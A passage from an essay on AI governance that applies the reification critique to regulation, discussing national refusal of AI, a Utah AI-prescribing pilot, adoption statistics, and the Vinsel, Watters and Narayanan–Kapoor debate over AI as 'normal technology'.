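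A country that refuses alone faces both kinds of cost, and its suppliers may refuse first. After American restrictions on two of Anthropic's models, a commentary from the Oxford Internet Institute warned Europeans that being large users gives them leverage mainly over companies that want to keep their business, and that the power to shape technology depends on capacities built over time. A country that can't build any AI of its own may have to choose between accepting a foreign company's terms and going without. This seriously limits refusal, but most governments already have another capacity, which is their authority over roads, hospitals and schools. California used its authority over roads to keep Waymo off its freeways, and did not need to build a driverless car to do so.

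### What the reification critique adds to regulation

Regulators usually ask whether a product is safe enough, but a reader of Lukács would first ask how it came to look like the obvious answer. Utah's regulators wanted to know whether an AI can prescribe acne cream safely. They could also have asked why seeing a doctor about acne is so slow or expensive that patients want a machine instead, and whether nurses or pharmacists could prescribe from the same short list. If letting nurses or pharmacists prescribe would have worked, but was passed over for reasons that were not purely technical, the pilot would meet the criterion for a social choice. That wouldn't make it a bad choice, but people could then discuss it as a choice.

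The critique also changes how we read adoption figures. "Ninety per cent of companies have adopted AI" makes the spread of AI sound like a natural process. Vinsel (2026), in *GenAI as Normal Technology Adoption*, thinks that people are taking up these tools in an ordinary way, by watching others and keeping what works. But he adds that where superiors force workers to use a tool, the managers are the real adopters. A survey that counts those workers as adopters presents a management decision as a general trend. One practical remedy is for workers to have their own experts, as the union at Kongsberg did, which a safety rule for the finished product doesn't provide.

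Watters (2026), a critic of educational technology, goes further in *Refusing "Normal Technology"*. She objects that even the word "normal" implies that science always moves in one direction, called progress. Drawing on David Noble, she argues that the interests of companies and the military shape that direction, and that people can refuse it. Narayanan and Kapoor also reject determinism, but they write that AI is not going away, so she does disagree with them. Her case is weaker where she relies on AI not working as advertised, because that objection no longer holds once AI works. Someone who wants children to learn to write, for example, can object to a chatbot because it writes well.

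The critique doesn't tell regulators which uses to refuse, and knowing that managers chose a system is no evidence that it harms anyone. Critics also risk applying it to only one side. Kapoor and colleagues complain about people who treat existing professions and procedures as fixed points to which technology has to adapt. Those arrangements are second nature as well. A law that lets only doctors prescribe an acne cream protects patients, but it also protects doctors' incomes, and it can come to seem as natural to patients as the price of linen did to the weaver.
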